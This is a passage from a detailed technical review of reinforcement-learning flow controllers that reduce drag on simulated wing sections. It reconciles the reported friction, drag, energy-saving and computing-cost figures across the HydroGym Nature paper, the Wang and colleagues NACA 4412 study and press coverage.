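A 38% cut in friction over that stretch would lower total drag by 10.3%, close to the reported 11%. If 38% were only the local peak and the average were closer to 25%, as with opposition control, total drag would fall by about 7%. The two published figures are therefore most consistent if the 38% is an average over the controlled region.

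The remaining gap, between 10.3% and 11%, is too small to interpret because it amounts to less than 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, the last digit that Wang and colleagues printed. Friction also varied along the chord. It was a little below the average for the whole side at 40% and 75% of the chord, and peaked at about 60%. A small fall in pressure drag could also account for the gap, though it is reasonable to assume no change, since opposition control left pressure drag at 0.0014 on this wing and the agents' jets also had to balance. Lagemann and colleagues do not state how their 11% divides between friction and pressure.

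By the same arithmetic, friction over the whole wing section fell by about 12%. That total includes friction on the front quarter and last 14% of the treated side, and on the whole untreated side. Because the wing is symmetrical, a second set of jets on the other side should reduce friction by roughly as much again, for a total of about 22%, but the team did not report testing this.

The 11% also depends on the wing having very little pressure drag to begin with. On the NACA 4412 at 5 degrees, which does produce lift, friction accounts for only 60% of the uncontrolled section's drag. If friction were spread evenly there too, a 38% cut over the same stretch would lower total drag by about 7%. A wing's shape and angle can therefore change the overall benefit even if the jets reduce friction by the same percentage.

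### How the 38% was reported

The less precise wording begins in the paper's abstract, where Lagemann and colleagues report a "38% friction-drag reduction on an unseen three-dimensional wing section" without saying that the reduction applies only to a controlled region. That limit first appears in the figure caption. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that friction fell by 38% over the whole wing.

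The 38% cut in friction did not apply to the whole wing, although Michigan Engineering's press release said "across the wing". According to the published drag split, friction is 89% of this wing's drag, so a 38% cut everywhere would have reduced total drag by about 34%. The press release gave the more useful number, an 11% reduction in total drag, in the same sentence, but did not explain why it was so much smaller.

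Infobae reported that AI had cut friction on a model wing by 38%, but left out both the controlled region and the 11%. It also described the wing as curved and three-dimensional. The simulated airflow is three-dimensional, but the wing has the same cross-section all along its span, without the taper, twist or tips of an aircraft wing.

Fuel use depends on total drag, not on friction alone. In the same article, Steven Brunton said that a 1% cut in the drag of global shipping could save billions of dollars in fuel. By that standard, an 11% cut in total drag would be very large, but the figure applies only to a short section of wing.

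### How the jets may reduce friction

Lagemann and colleagues propose that the agents reduce friction mainly by weakening the high-speed streaks, which have the highest friction beneath them, and by disturbing the vortices near them. They support this with a snapshot of the blowing and suction, which shows an organised pattern over the surface.

Opposition control responds to sinking fluid in the same way whether that fluid is moving quickly or slowly along the surface. The agents also receive the speed along the surface, so they can respond more strongly where fast fluid is sinking. Their response also need not be proportional to the vertical speed. These differences could explain why the agents did better than opposition control with measurements from the same height.

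The image is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Weaker streaks could cause the lower friction, or both could result from weaker vortices. One test, similar to Hamilton, Kim and Waleffe's deletions, would be to withhold the speed along the surface from the agents and measure how much of the 38% reduction remained.

If the boundary layer was still becoming fully turbulent near the front of the controlled stretch, part of the reduction may also come from the jets slowing that development, which would lower friction without acting on mature streaks. An average for the rear part alone would better indicate what the agents can do on larger wings.

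### Power, flight conditions and uncertainty

The reward counted only wall friction, so it did not penalize the agents for using power. For other flows in HydroGym, including a flat plate and a wing called the DRA2303, the team subtracts the power needed for control from the reward. It did not subtract that power in the channel where the wing agents trained, and the 11% does not include it either.

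The limit on jet speed caps one part of the power the jets use, the power carried by their moving air. In 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated this part as ½|v_wall|³, with speeds expressed as fractions of the flight speed. On the same scale, the power lost to friction is 2u_τ². If every jet always ran at its maximum speed, u_τ, the ratio of jet power to friction power would be u_τ/4. Since u_τ is about 5% of the flight speed, this part would be about 1.3% of the power lost to friction in the controlled region, far less than the 38% the jets save.

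This estimate leaves out the work of pushing air against the pressure at the surface, losses in pumps and valves, and the power for sensors and computers. In a follow-up study, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the work against pressure and found an input power of up to 3.8% in one part of the NACA 4412, which is still small compared with a 38% reduction in friction. The larger unknown is how efficiently real hardware could produce such fast and finely spaced jets.

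The simulation also gave the agents exact air velocities just above the surface, with no noise or faulty sensors. Lagemann and colleagues describe these inputs as measurements "accessible in real-world scenarios", but the wing test did not examine how much performance the agents would lose with poorer measurements.

The test covers only one wing shape, angle and Reynolds number, and it treats air as incompressible, which is a good approximation for a model aircraft but not for an airliner. HydroGym also simulates the DRA2303 wing at up to 70% of the speed of sound, but the transfer test did not include it. Lagemann and colleagues warn that jets on that wing could set off weak shock waves, and that reducing friction might increase pressure drag or reduce lift.

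A higher Reynolds number could also weaken the result because very long structures appear further from the wall and increasingly affect friction at the surface. These structures appear above an Re_τ of about 1,000, roughly five times the value towards the rear of the test wing, and some are more than six times as long as the boundary layer is thick. Lagemann and colleagues note that a method aimed only at the near-wall cycle, like that of the wing agents, may become less effective under those conditions.

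Neither the 38% nor the 11% comes with a margin of error. Because turbulence fluctuates and the simulation is short, averaging over a different quarter of a second would give a slightly different result. Two networks trained in the same way can also behave differently, and Lagemann and colleagues do not report how much the wing result varies from one trained network to the next.

The two published totals for opposition control on the NACA 4412 differ by 1.3 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the first kind of error. On the NACA 0012, the agents beat opposition control by about 4 points, so an error of about 1.3 points would change the exact figures but not which method did better. In April 2026, four months before the Nature publication, Wang and colleagues described the HydroGym transfer results as "preliminary".

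## A second wing simulation that counts the energy spent

In a study posted in April 2026 and later revised, Wang and colleagues simulated the NACA 4412 wing at 5 degrees. This is a harder case than the HydroGym wing because the pressure rises steeply towards the rear. Re_c stayed at 200,000. For the revision, they also trained controllers with a reward that subtracted the power used for blowing and suction, which the HydroGym agents' reward did not include.

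The approach dates from a 2025 talk for the American Physical Society, *Zero-shot generalizable deep reinforcement learning for drag-reduction control on turbulent wing sections*. Wang, Suarez and Vinuesa proposed dividing the wing's upper surface into blocks and training a controller for each block in a channel with similar flow. They reported in their abstract that this beat opposition control, but gave no numbers.

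### Four blocks and four channels

The controlled stretch again ran from 25% to 86% of the chord. No channel could match the flow in the rear block, where β climbed from about 2.5 to 11.6, so Wang and colleagues made the wing's flow easier to imitate by steadily sucking in air through the whole controlled stretch. The suction speed was 0.2% of the flight speed, or 3 centimetres per second on a model wing flying at 15 metres per second. Suction removes the slowest air and leaves a thinner boundary layer that is less likely to separate.

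In the table below, the value before each arrow is for the uncontrolled wing and the value after it is for the wing with suction.

| Part of the chord | Re_θ | Shape factor, H | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40% | 365 → 352 | 1.70 → 1.65 | 0.39 → 0.30 |
| 40–50% | 522 → 461 | 1.69 → 1.63 | 0.73 → 0.51 |
| 50–70% | 739 → 613 | 1.72 → 1.63 | 1.42 → 0.82 |
| 70–86% | 1,074 → 867 | 1.87 → 1.70 | 5.27 → 2.38 |

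With suction on, the team matched each channel on momentum thickness and shape factor. It adjusted the channel's flow rate to get the right Re_θ, then added an artificial force that damped vertical motion near the wall until the shape factor agreed to within about 3%. For the rear block, this force acted up to 100 wall units from the wall, far above the 15 wall units at which the controllers measure the flow.

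Turbulence can differ even when the two averages match. Without suction, the peak squared fluctuation in speed along the surface was only slightly higher on the wing than in the channels. With suction on the wing and damping in the channels, the peak was 5.8 to 6.5 on the wing and 8.1 to 9.3 in the channels, in wall units. The changes that made the rear block trainable therefore made the channels a worse match for the wing on this measure.

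Each controller is a small network with two inputs, one hidden layer of eight units and one output, for a total of 33 adjustable numbers. Training was unsteady, and in two of the channels the average reward over the last 20 of 100 training episodes was slightly negative, partly because the algorithm adds random noise to the jets to explore. The team kept the best-scoring controller from each run and tested it without the noise. In all seven channels (three without damping and four with it), the learned controllers' net energy saving was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points higher than that of opposition control.

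### What net energy saving counts

Net energy saving is the power saved by lower drag minus the modelled power spent on control, as a fraction of the power needed without control:

NES = (P₀ − P_c − P_in) / P₀

P₀ is the drag of the uncontrolled wing multiplied by the flight speed, P_c is the same quantity with control, and P_in is the power used for blowing and suction. In a channel, which has no pressure drag, the formula uses only friction.

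For the jets, P_in is the work of moving air through the surface against the local pressure, p × v_wall per unit area, plus the kinetic energy of the moving air, ½ρv_wall³. The total was 0.10% of P₀ for the learned controllers on the wing and 0.04% for opposition control. Wang and colleagues estimated that the steady suction used another 0.14%.

These figures cover the energy spent at the wing's surface. They leave out the power to supply and remove air through ducts, the losses in pumps and valves, and the electricity for sensors and computers.

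The jets' calculated energy use also depends on how the calculation treats places where the air does work on a jet instead of the reverse. In the channel for the 40–50% stretch, one learned controller's net saving fell from 28.4% under the team's main convention to 25.2% when only the work done by the jets counted, as the pressure part of its energy use rose from 1.6% to 4.9%. But Wang and colleagues describe the main convention as counting work in both directions as energy spent, which should make the energy use higher, not lower. Letting positive and negative work cancel before taking the absolute value would explain the discrepancy. On the wing, the jets use so little energy that tripling it would lower the net saving by only 0.2 points.

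The estimate for the steady suction matters more. It counts only the energy associated with the change in surface pressure that the suction causes. This change averages 0.025 of the dynamic pressure, ½ρU², where U is the flight speed. Multiplying the suction speed (0.002 of the flight speed) by the length of the controlled stretch (0.61 chords) and by 0.025, then dividing by the drag coefficient of 0.0214, reproduces the 0.14%.

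A real pump would work against a larger pressure difference, because the air above a lifting wing is at a lower pressure than the surrounding air and the pump has to compress it before releasing it. If the pressure over the controlled stretch were lower by half the dynamic pressure on average, a plausible but assumed value, the same calculation would give almost 3% instead of 0.14%. That would reduce a net saving of 10.9% to about 8%, before any losses in the pump. Releasing the air backwards could recover some of the power as thrust.

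### Where the 11.1% comes from

The changes below are for the whole wing section, compared with the wing without any control.

| With steady suction | Friction drag | Pressure drag | Total drag | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction alone | +9.7% | −22.9% | −3.5% | 3.4% |
| Suction and opposition control | +3.8% | −27.5% | −8.9% | 8.8% |
| Suction and learned controllers | −0.1% | −27.2% | −11.1% | 10.9% |

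Suction keeps the flow attached for longer and narrows the wake, which lowers pressure drag. It also brings faster air closer to the surface, which raises friction. The learned controllers removed this extra friction, so almost all of the 11.1% drag reduction comes from lower pressure drag.

The suction produced only part of that saving. Adding the learned controllers lowered total drag by a further 7.6 points, about 5.8 from friction and 1.7 from pressure drag. Opposition control lowered pressure drag by a similar amount and did worse only because it reduced friction less.

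Lift also rose by 9.4% with suction and the learned controllers, and the ratio of lift to drag went from 40.3 to 49.5. Wang and colleagues give the gain in lift less weight than the fall in drag. On a full wing with tips, more lift at the same angle also means more induced drag, the drag that comes from producing lift. The simulated slice has no tips, so it has no induced drag.

### The lead over opposition control

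The learned controllers' lead over opposition control sounds small or large depending on how one expresses it. Wang and colleagues give it as 2.1 percentage points, 24.7% and 40.5%, and label the percentages differently in their results and their discussion. The table of net savings shows roughly where each number comes from:

- Subtracting 8.75% from 10.87% gives 2.1 percentage points.
- Dividing those 2.1 points by opposition control's whole saving of 8.75% gives about 24%.
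- Suction alone saved 3.39%. Beyond that, the learned controllers added 7.48 points and opposition control added 5.36, so the learned controllers added about 40% more.

The 40% is a reasonable measure of how much better the learned jets did than the hand-written rule, because suction helped both equally. The 2.1 points is the more relevant figure for the wing's energy use.

Averaged over the controlled stretch, the local net saving was 21.5% for the learned controllers and 13.4% for opposition control. These figures cover only friction, are measured against the wing with suction already running, and exclude the suction pump's power, so they cannot be compared with the 10.9%.

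The comparison slightly favours the learned controllers. Wang and colleagues tuned opposition control for the wing with suction, and halving its strength from the usual α = 1 raised the local net saving from −0.4% to 13.4%. But they tried only five combinations of strength and measuring height, in runs of about two flow-over times each, and used the best one over the whole stretch, whereas the learned control had a separate network for each block.

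### Two different figures of 11%

The 11.1% drag reduction on the NACA 4412 and the 11% in the Nature paper are separate results from different wings and methods. The Nature paper's HydroGym result came from a single controller on a wing without lift, and nearly all of the reduction was in friction. On the NACA 4412, the reduction was almost entirely in pressure drag, and the jets still balanced, but the steady suction underneath them did not.

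Removing the suction gives a fairer comparison, because any drag reduction then comes from the jets alone. On the NACA 4412, the jets lowered total drag by 5.2%, about half as much as on the HydroGym wing.

The April version's description of the HydroGym result also conflicts with the Nature paper. Wang and colleagues wrote that the learned controller beat opposition control on the symmetrical wing "by 38% in total drag reduction", but Lagemann and colleagues use 38% for the cut in local friction. Both statements could be true only if opposition control had lowered that wing's total drag by about 8%, and the published value is 6.8%. Wang and Vinuesa worked on both papers, so a correction or explanation from them would be useful.

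### What happened without suction

Without suction, the team could train controllers only for the stretch from 25% to 70% of the chord, and it left the rear block without jets. The net energy saving was 5.0%, compared with 3.7% for opposition control, which covered the whole stretch. Friction rose in the uncontrolled rear block, where the net saving was −5.9%.

The team then tried steady blowing in the rear block, at 0.2% of the flight speed. The net saving in that block rose to 25.5%, but the saving for the whole wing fell to 4.8%. Blowing lowered friction but cancelled most of the small reduction in pressure drag that the jets had achieved without it.

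The supplement to the early version breaks the friction cuts down by block, for controllers whose reward counted friction alone. Wang and colleagues found the following reductions in the channels and on the wing:

| Part of the chord | Average β | Opposition control: channel / wing | Learned controllers: channel / wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40% | 0.39 | 25.3% / 23.8% | 34.1% / 36.5% |
| 40–50% | 0.73 | 22.8% / 26.6% | 30.0% / 42.3% |
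| 50–70% | 1.42 | 22.1% / 20.2% | 27.0% / 25.7% |
| 70–86% | 5.27 | no channel / 13.5% | no channel / no controller |

This is good evidence that the controllers transferred to the wing. In the two front blocks, they did better on the wing than in the channels where they had trained, and much better between 40% and 50% of the chord. The jets further forward had already changed the air arriving there, which may explain the large difference. Between 50% and 70%, the controllers did only about a point worse on the wing than in the channels.

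The table also suggests that a stronger adverse pressure gradient narrows the learned controllers' lead over opposition control. They led by 13 to 16 points in the two front blocks and by 5.5 points between 50% and 70%. In the revised study, where the reward accounted for the jets' power use, the two methods had almost the same net saving in that third block, because the power the learned controllers used offset most of their extra friction reduction. Opposition control weakened further back, from 20.2% to 13.5%.

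Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the streaks and vortices shifting outwards from the fixed measuring height, so that the speeds measured there carry less information about friction. Their data on the controlled flow fit this explanation. Fast air at the measuring height goes with high friction below it when there is no control, but with low friction under the learned controllers. At about 65% of the chord, this correlation reached −0.70 in the channel but only −0.45 on the wing.

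The learned controllers lowered friction on both the wing and the matching channel, but they also changed the turbulence in different ways. At 42% of the wing's chord, with suction on, they reduced the sideways spacing of the strongest streaks from 101 to 85 wall units, while in the channel they increased it from 162 to 197. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism that makes the transfer work.

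### Mismatched channels and missing inputs

To test how much the matching matters, Wang and colleagues ran the controller for the front block in the channel for the 50–70% stretch, both with suction conditions. Its net saving was 23.9%, compared with 28.3% for the controller trained in that channel and 22.5% for opposition control, the hand-written rule. The mismatched controller kept only about a quarter of the matched controller's advantage over opposition control.

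The effect was milder in a test on the wing, where the team replaced the four blocks with two, using the front controller from 25% to 65% of the chord and the rear controller for the rest. The average local net saving fell only from 21.5% to 20.8%, with a dip where the two controllers met. The run lasted about two flow-over times, too short for the 0.7-point difference to mean much, so coarse matching may be enough on this wing.

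Choosing the channels requires data from the wing, which have so far come from detailed simulations. The team checked whether these could be replaced by a simulation that needs far less computation, because it computes the average flow and uses a model for all the turbulence. This simpler simulation overestimated the shape factor by 4.9% to 8.5% and underestimated Re_θ by 7.3% to 10.5%, mostly outside the 5% tolerance the team had set for its channels. It also underestimated friction, which the controllers need to scale their inputs and jet speeds. Wang and colleagues did not run controllers chosen using the simpler simulation.

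Other tests were about what the controllers measure. They all used the channel for the front block without suction, which has the same Re_τ (206) as the HydroGym training channel.

| Height of measurement | Net saving, opposition control | Net saving, learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wall units | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| 15 wall units | 24.6% | 30.9% |
| 25 wall units | −49.8% | 11.2% |

Both methods work best at 15 wall units, but the learned controllers' performance drops much less when the height is poorly chosen. The team trained a new controller at each height, so the result does not show what would happen if the height changed after training.

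The team also tested networks that received only one of the two inputs, which helps explain why the agents beat opposition control. A network that received only the vertical speed cut friction by 25.3%, hardly more than the 25.0% from opposition control. Its response was nearly linear, with almost the same slope as the hand-written rule, so reinforcement learning had more or less rediscovered opposition control. A network that received only the speed along the surface cut friction by 27.8%, and the main controller, with both inputs, cut it by 31.4%. Most of the improvement over opposition control therefore depends on information about the streaks.

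Drag also depends on how a controller uses that information. Wang and colleagues tried two simple rules, one that set the jets in proportion to the speed along the surface and one that combined this speed with the vertical speed. Both increased drag, while the network, which responds nonlinearly to the speed along the surface, reduced it.

On the wing, the learned jets formed larger patterns than opposition control did. In April, the team described patches of blowing and suction several boundary-layer thicknesses across, and compared them to travelling waves, a known, pre-programmed method of drag reduction. The team based this comparison on still images of the flow. Measuring whether the patches travel as waves would require a sequence over time.

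### How certain the differences are

Unlike the HydroGym test, the revised study includes an estimate of sampling error. Wang and colleagues discarded the first six flow-over times of each run, averaged the drag over successive segments of the rest, and allowed for the similarity between neighbouring segments. With suction on, drag was 2.4% lower under the learned controllers than under opposition control, with an approximate 95% interval of 2.0% to 2.8%. Random fluctuation within these runs is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

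The interval covers only that kind of error. Each case on the wing started from a single initial flow, and a different start could give a somewhat different average. The interval also excludes the variation between networks from separate training runs, which could be considerable because the training was so unsteady.

### Changes between the two versions

The abstract of the first version led with a 28.7% cut in friction and a 10.7% cut in total drag. The revised abstract omits the friction figure and reports an 11.1% cut in total drag and a 10.9% net energy saving.

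| With steady suction | April 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Lower friction | Lower friction minus input power |
| Total drag, suction alone | −4.2% | −3.5% |
| Total drag, opposition control | −10.2% | −8.9% |
| Total drag, learned controllers | −10.7% | −11.1% |
| Friction drag, learned controllers | +1.6% | −0.1% |

Dropping the 28.7% friction figure was an improvement, because it covered only the controlled stretch and was measured against the wing with suction, where suction had already raised friction. Over the whole section, friction drag was 1.6% higher than on the uncontrolled wing. The 28.7% is also doubtful, because the discussion in the same version gives the average friction cut as 27.9%, while the results give 28.7% as the fall in pressure drag.

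The more important change is in the comparison with opposition control. In April, the learned controllers led by only half a point of total drag, and in the revision they lead by 2.2 points. Most of the increase comes from opposition control, whose result fell by 1.3 points, while the learned controllers' result rose by 0.4. Longer averaging and different settings for opposition control could both have contributed. The 1.3-point shift is large compared with the sampling interval, so the size of the learned controllers' lead is less certain than the interval implies, although they led in both versions.

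## How much computing the method saved

Longer wing simulations would establish how much the learned controllers outperform opposition control, but they require a great deal of computing. Wang and colleagues needed about a million core-hours to simulate ten flow-over times of the uncontrolled NACA 4412. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour, so a single core would have taken about 114 years. For a model aircraft, ten flow-over times are about 0.13 seconds of flight.

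Training the agents in a channel avoided repeated wing simulations while they learned, but the project still needed some. The most quoted figure, a 10,000-fold saving, is an estimate of how much less computing it takes to gather experience in a channel than on a wing. Neither team trained a controller on a wing to check it.

### Why turbulence is expensive to simulate

Large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity smooths out the smallest. A simulation that resolves them all needs a region big enough for the largest eddies and a grid fine enough for the smallest, whose size is roughly the Kolmogorov length:

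η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

Here ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy, per unit of mass. For large eddies of speed U and size L, ε is roughly U³/L. Substituting this gives the ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest:

L/η ≈ (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4)

The cost of the simulation follows in three steps:

1. The number of grid points in each direction grows as Re^(3/4), so the number in three dimensions grows as Re^(9/4).
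2. Fluid should not cross much more than one grid cell per time step. A finer grid therefore needs shorter steps, and their number also grows as Re^(3/4).
3. Multiplying the two gives a total cost that grows as Re³.

Doubling the Reynolds number means a simulation takes about 8 times as much computing, so going from the test wing's 200,000 to an industrial 20 million takes about a million times as much. This rule is rough, because eddies near a wall follow their own scaling and large-eddy simulation leaves out the smallest eddies. The amount of computing also depends on the grid researchers choose. For flow past a cylinder, Wang and colleagues cite studies in which the computing needed for training rose more than tenfold between Reynolds numbers of 300–400 and 3,900.

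Steven Brunton's remark that full-scale simulation may be a century away is plausible by this rule. A millionfold increase in computing power requires about 20 doublings, which would take 40 years if power doubled every two years, or a century if it doubled every five. A whole aircraft also has far more surface to simulate than a narrow slice of wing.

Training the agents multiplies the computing needed because it requires many simulated runs. Lagemann and colleagues report that their software already handles about a billion unknowns on full aircraft shapes. Training on a simulation that large would take more than 500 graphics processors and 50 terabytes of memory per training run. Each snapshot of the flow fills 75 gigabytes, so a test of 200 control steps produces 15 terabytes.

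### Rebuilding the estimate of 10,500

Wang and colleagues compare the wing and the channel with a formula for the cost of gathering experience:

Γ = N_grid / (N_penv × Δt⁺)

N_grid is the number of grid points, Δt⁺ is the simulation's time step in wall units, and N_penv is the number of agents that learn in parallel. More grid points increase the computing each step requires, and shorter steps increase the number of steps. With more agents, the same computing produces more experience to learn from. A lower Γ is therefore better.

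For the stretch from 40% to 50% of the chord, Wang and colleagues estimate that Γ is 10,500 times higher on the wing than in the matching channel. They give two of the three factors, and division supplies the third:

| Factor | Wing compared with channel |
|---|---|
| Grid points | about 175 times more |
| Time step | about 3 times shorter |
| Agents learning in parallel | about 20 times fewer |
| Cost of experience, Γ | 175 × 3 × 20 = 10,500 times higher |

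Simulating the wing requires more grid points because the grid has to cover the whole wing section and its wake, even when only a small part of the surface has jets. It also requires shorter time steps because the turbulence near the front edge is very fine.

All 4,410 agents in this channel can pool what they learn because every point on a channel wall is statistically like every other. On a wing, the boundary layer changes from front to rear, so Wang and colleagues assume that only agents at the same distance from the front edge can share experience. By their counting rule, that leaves 297 agents. A full training run of 100 episodes, with 2,500 jet updates in each, would produce 1.1 billion experiences in the channel and about 74 million on the wing.

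These published counts do not quite reproduce the estimate. The ratio of 4,410 to 297 is about 15, but the estimate uses 20. The channel has 368,640 grid points and the wing about 220 million, a ratio of nearly 600, but the estimate uses 175. That figure fits the larger grid that the team used for the next channel, which covers 50–70% of the chord. With the published counts for the correct channel, the formula gives about 26,500, so the claimed saving of roughly four orders of magnitude still holds if one accepts the formula.

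Direct training would also need about nine times more controllers, according to Wang and colleagues. That figure probably comes from the wing's grid, which has 34 columns of cells along the controlled stretch. Using one controller for each column, instead of one for each of four blocks, would take 8.5 times as many. Nine times more controllers need not mean nine times more computing, because all 34 could learn during the same wing simulation. It would therefore be misleading to multiply 10,500 by nine and report a saving of almost 100,000.

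### The assumption about parallel agents

The factor of 20 is much less certain than the other two because it depends on what one assumes about direct training. When Wang and colleagues used their trained controllers on the wing, they treated the flow within each block as roughly uniform and counted 111,078 agents over the controlled stretch. Under the same assumption, direct training would have about 18,000 agents in the block from 40% to 50% of the chord, four times as many as in that block's channel. This factor would then favor training on the wing, and the overall saving would fall to a factor of between 130 and 430, depending on which grid count one uses.

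That comparison probably underestimates how much computing direct training would need. Friction varies along each block of the wing, so agents in different places could receive different rewards for the same action, which would make learning harder. But the controllers trained in the channels work without accounting for that variation.

Learning also doesn't increase in proportion to the number of agents, because neighbouring agents often sit over the same streak and all of them receive the same reward, averaged over the whole wall. The channel is about 880 wall units wide, enough for nine slow streaks side by side, while the wing slice has room for about 25. The 4,410 agents in the channel therefore probably don't gather 15 times as much useful information as the 297 on the wing.

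The published factors for grid points and time step give a 525-fold saving, even without any advantage from parallel agents. It is therefore much safer to assume a saving in the hundreds than one of 10,000, and the smaller saving would still make the difference in whether a research group could run the training at all.

### 10,000, 100 and 60

Several figures for the saving are in circulation, and they measure different things.

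| Figure | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 times | Wang and colleagues | Cost of gathering experience for one controller on the NACA 4412 |
| More than 10,000 times | Lagemann and colleagues | The same kind of estimate for the HydroGym wing |
| About 60 times | Lagemann and colleagues | Elapsed time, including periodic checks on the full wing |
| 10,000 times cheaper and 100 times faster | Michigan Engineering | Training in the channel compared with training on the wing |

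Lagemann and colleagues describe their figure of 10,000 as a saving in exploration costs, in "computational time" and in core-hours. The first description fits best, because they calculated the figure without measured core-hours and assumed that updating a grid point takes the same amount of computing in both flows.

The factor of 60 is a better guide to how long a project would take. If the search in the channel takes one ten-thousandth of the time of direct training, nearly all of the remaining one-sixtieth must go to the checks on the wing. Speeding up the channel search further would therefore hardly shorten the project, but running fewer or shorter checks would. Lagemann and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 60, and elapsed time also depends on how many processors each simulation can use.

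The "100 times faster" in the press release doesn't exactly match any claim in the preprint of the Nature paper. It may be the factor of 60 rounded to a power of ten, or it may come from the statement that the channel needs roughly 100 times fewer grid points. The cut of up to 65% in trial and error, also in the press release, comes from a separate HydroGym experiment that used a different training method and did not involve the wing.

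### What training on the wing might have cost

The core-hours needed to train on the wing can be roughly estimated from the published figures. One training episode lasts 1,500 wall units of time, or about 1.9 flow-over times on the NACA 4412. At a million core-hours for ten flow-over times, an episode on the wing would take about 190,000 core-hours. A run of 100 episodes would take about 19 million, or 79 days on 10,000 cores. If training took 20 times as many episodes because fewer agents ran in parallel, the total would be 380 million core-hours.

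The same 100 episodes in a channel should take about 36,000 core-hours, which is 19 million divided by the factor of 525 from the grid and time step. Wang and colleagues measured both flows on the same type of processor and found that even running a finished controller on the wing takes substantially more computing per episode than training in the channel. This supports the large difference in computing per episode, but doesn't establish how many episodes training directly on the wing would need.

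Training directly on the wing might need less computing than expected, for example if it started from a controller already trained in a channel. It might also fail, since training was unsteady even in the channels. Or it might produce a better controller, because the agents could learn about the pressure gradient and how jets near the front affect the flow behind them. The computing saved doesn't measure how much drag reduction the team gave up by training on a simpler flow.

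Because training took little computing, Wang and colleagues could also run more experiments. They trained at least 12 controllers for the revised study, seven for the main channels and five to test other rewards, measuring heights and inputs. The same experiments on the wing, at 19 million core-hours per controller, would have taken about 230 million core-hours. The extra runs showed that the agents benefit from sensing the speed along the surface.

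### The wing simulations that remained

The channels replaced detailed simulations of the wing only for the learning itself. The rest of the work still relied on them in several ways:

- Choosing the channels and scaling the controllers took data on the boundary layer and the friction along the wing.
- The strength of the steady suction came from an earlier series of simulations of the same wing.
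- Tuning opposition control for the wing with suction took five short runs.
- The final tests had to run on the wing, since no channel can give the wing's total drag.

The revised study reports seven simulations of the wing flow, including the two without jets. If each ran for ten flow-over times, together they used about 7 million core-hours, while training in the seven main channels would have used roughly 250,000. By this estimate, the wing simulations took more than 95% of the computing.

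The HydroGym test probably took a similar amount of computing for each version of the flow. Its slice of wing was half as wide and had about half as many grid points, but the averages took about 20 flow-over times to settle instead of ten. If each grid point took the same amount of computing per flow-over time, the total is again about a million core-hours.

Some of the wing data already existed, so the teams did not have to generate it again. A designer with a new wing shape would have no existing data. One detailed simulation would be enough to choose the channels and scale the controllers for one flight condition, but another speed or angle would need new data.

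### A cheaper source of wing data

The simpler simulation that Wang and colleagues tried as a substitute used the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations (RANS). It was two-dimensional and had about 250,000 cells, while the detailed simulation had nearly 900 times as many grid points.

RANS had errors of roughly 5% to 10% in the shape factor and Re_θ, mostly above the team's tolerance for matching a channel. Without suction, it also underestimated friction drag by 11.0%, pressure drag by 9.2% and total drag by 10.3%. With suction, the error in pressure drag grew to 15.2%. Lift was within about 2% in both cases. RANS still predicted the effect of suction fairly well, giving a 4.7% fall in total drag, compared with about 3.7% in the detailed simulation.

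These errors may be small enough for choosing and scaling a controller. An 11% error in friction causes an error of only about 6% in the friction velocity, so the controllers would measure the flow about 16 wall units from the surface instead of 15. A 10% error in Re_θ is also small compared with the mismatch in the team's channel test, where Re_θ differed by almost a factor of two and the controller still did slightly better than opposition control.

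However, the errors in friction are larger towards the rear of the wing, where control is already hardest. Even if controllers set up from RANS data worked there, RANS could not replace the final test, because it does not compute the individual eddies the jets respond to.

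## Tests of whether learned control carries over to other flows

Besides the transfer from channel to wing, Lagemann and colleagues tested transfer between several flows past cylinders. The cylinder tests support the conclusion that earlier training in a related flow speeds up later training. The researchers go further and treat all of the transfer results as evidence that the agents uncover essential physics.

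A controller may not work in other flows if its response suits only the size, strength and timing of the eddies in one flow. Transfer tests measure how far these can change before the response stops helping. A controller can be this narrow without having memorised a flow. None of the controllers is likely to have done that, because turbulence never repeats exactly and the networks in the second wing study were far too small to store a record of it.

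### The HydroGym platform

Lagemann and colleagues count 61 environments in HydroGym, each a simulated flow with sensors, a means of control and a reward. Their tables list only 55 combinations of shape and flow condition, so the total probably includes variants of the same flow. The shapes include cylinders, spheres, cubes, wings, open cavities, rocket-style nozzles and a narrowed pipe that resembles a blocked airway. Depending on the flow, a controller can drive jets, rotate a surface, send waves along it or change the temperature of the incoming fluid. The smallest simulation has 4,096 grid points and the largest about 1.6 billion cells.

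Six solvers, the programs that calculate the flow, run these environments:

- Two belong to m-AIA, software from RWTH Aachen. One handles most of the slower flows and the other handles faster, compressible air.
- Nek5000 runs the wing and the channel in which the wing agents trained.
- Firedrake runs two-dimensional flows for quick trials.
- Two solvers written with JAX, a Python library, can also calculate how a small change in an action would alter the reward.

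The controller exchanges data with every solver through the same few commands. It sends an action and receives measurements and a reward, usually scaled between −1 and 1. A machine-learning researcher can therefore try a new algorithm without learning to operate a flow solver, and two groups can test their methods on the same problem.

The team checked its uncontrolled simulations against published results. For the two-dimensional cylinders, the frequency at which vortices form was within 1–3% of published values, and drag was usually within 5%. These checks make the uncontrolled flows credible, but they do not test how accurately the solvers calculate the jets' effect.

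Training the baseline controllers took more than 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 years on a single graphics processor. Even so, Lagemann and colleagues show learning results for only about a dozen of the platform's environments, a much narrower range of flows than the platform covers.

### Results within single flows

Most of HydroGym's results come from agents that trained and operated in the same flow. These results indicate roughly how much the benefit of control varies.

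| Flow | Means of control | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Three cylinders in a triangle, Re = 100, two-dimensional | Rotating each cylinder | About 90% less drag |
| Long round cylinder, Re = 3,900, three-dimensional | Pairs of jets along its length, run by several agents | About 8% less drag |
| NACA 0012 wing at 20 degrees, in a gust at twice the flight speed | Three jets at the front edge | About 20% smaller swings in load |
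| Two-dimensional turbulence driven by a regular force | Adding smaller-scale forcing to increase mixing | 65% less training with a differentiable solver |

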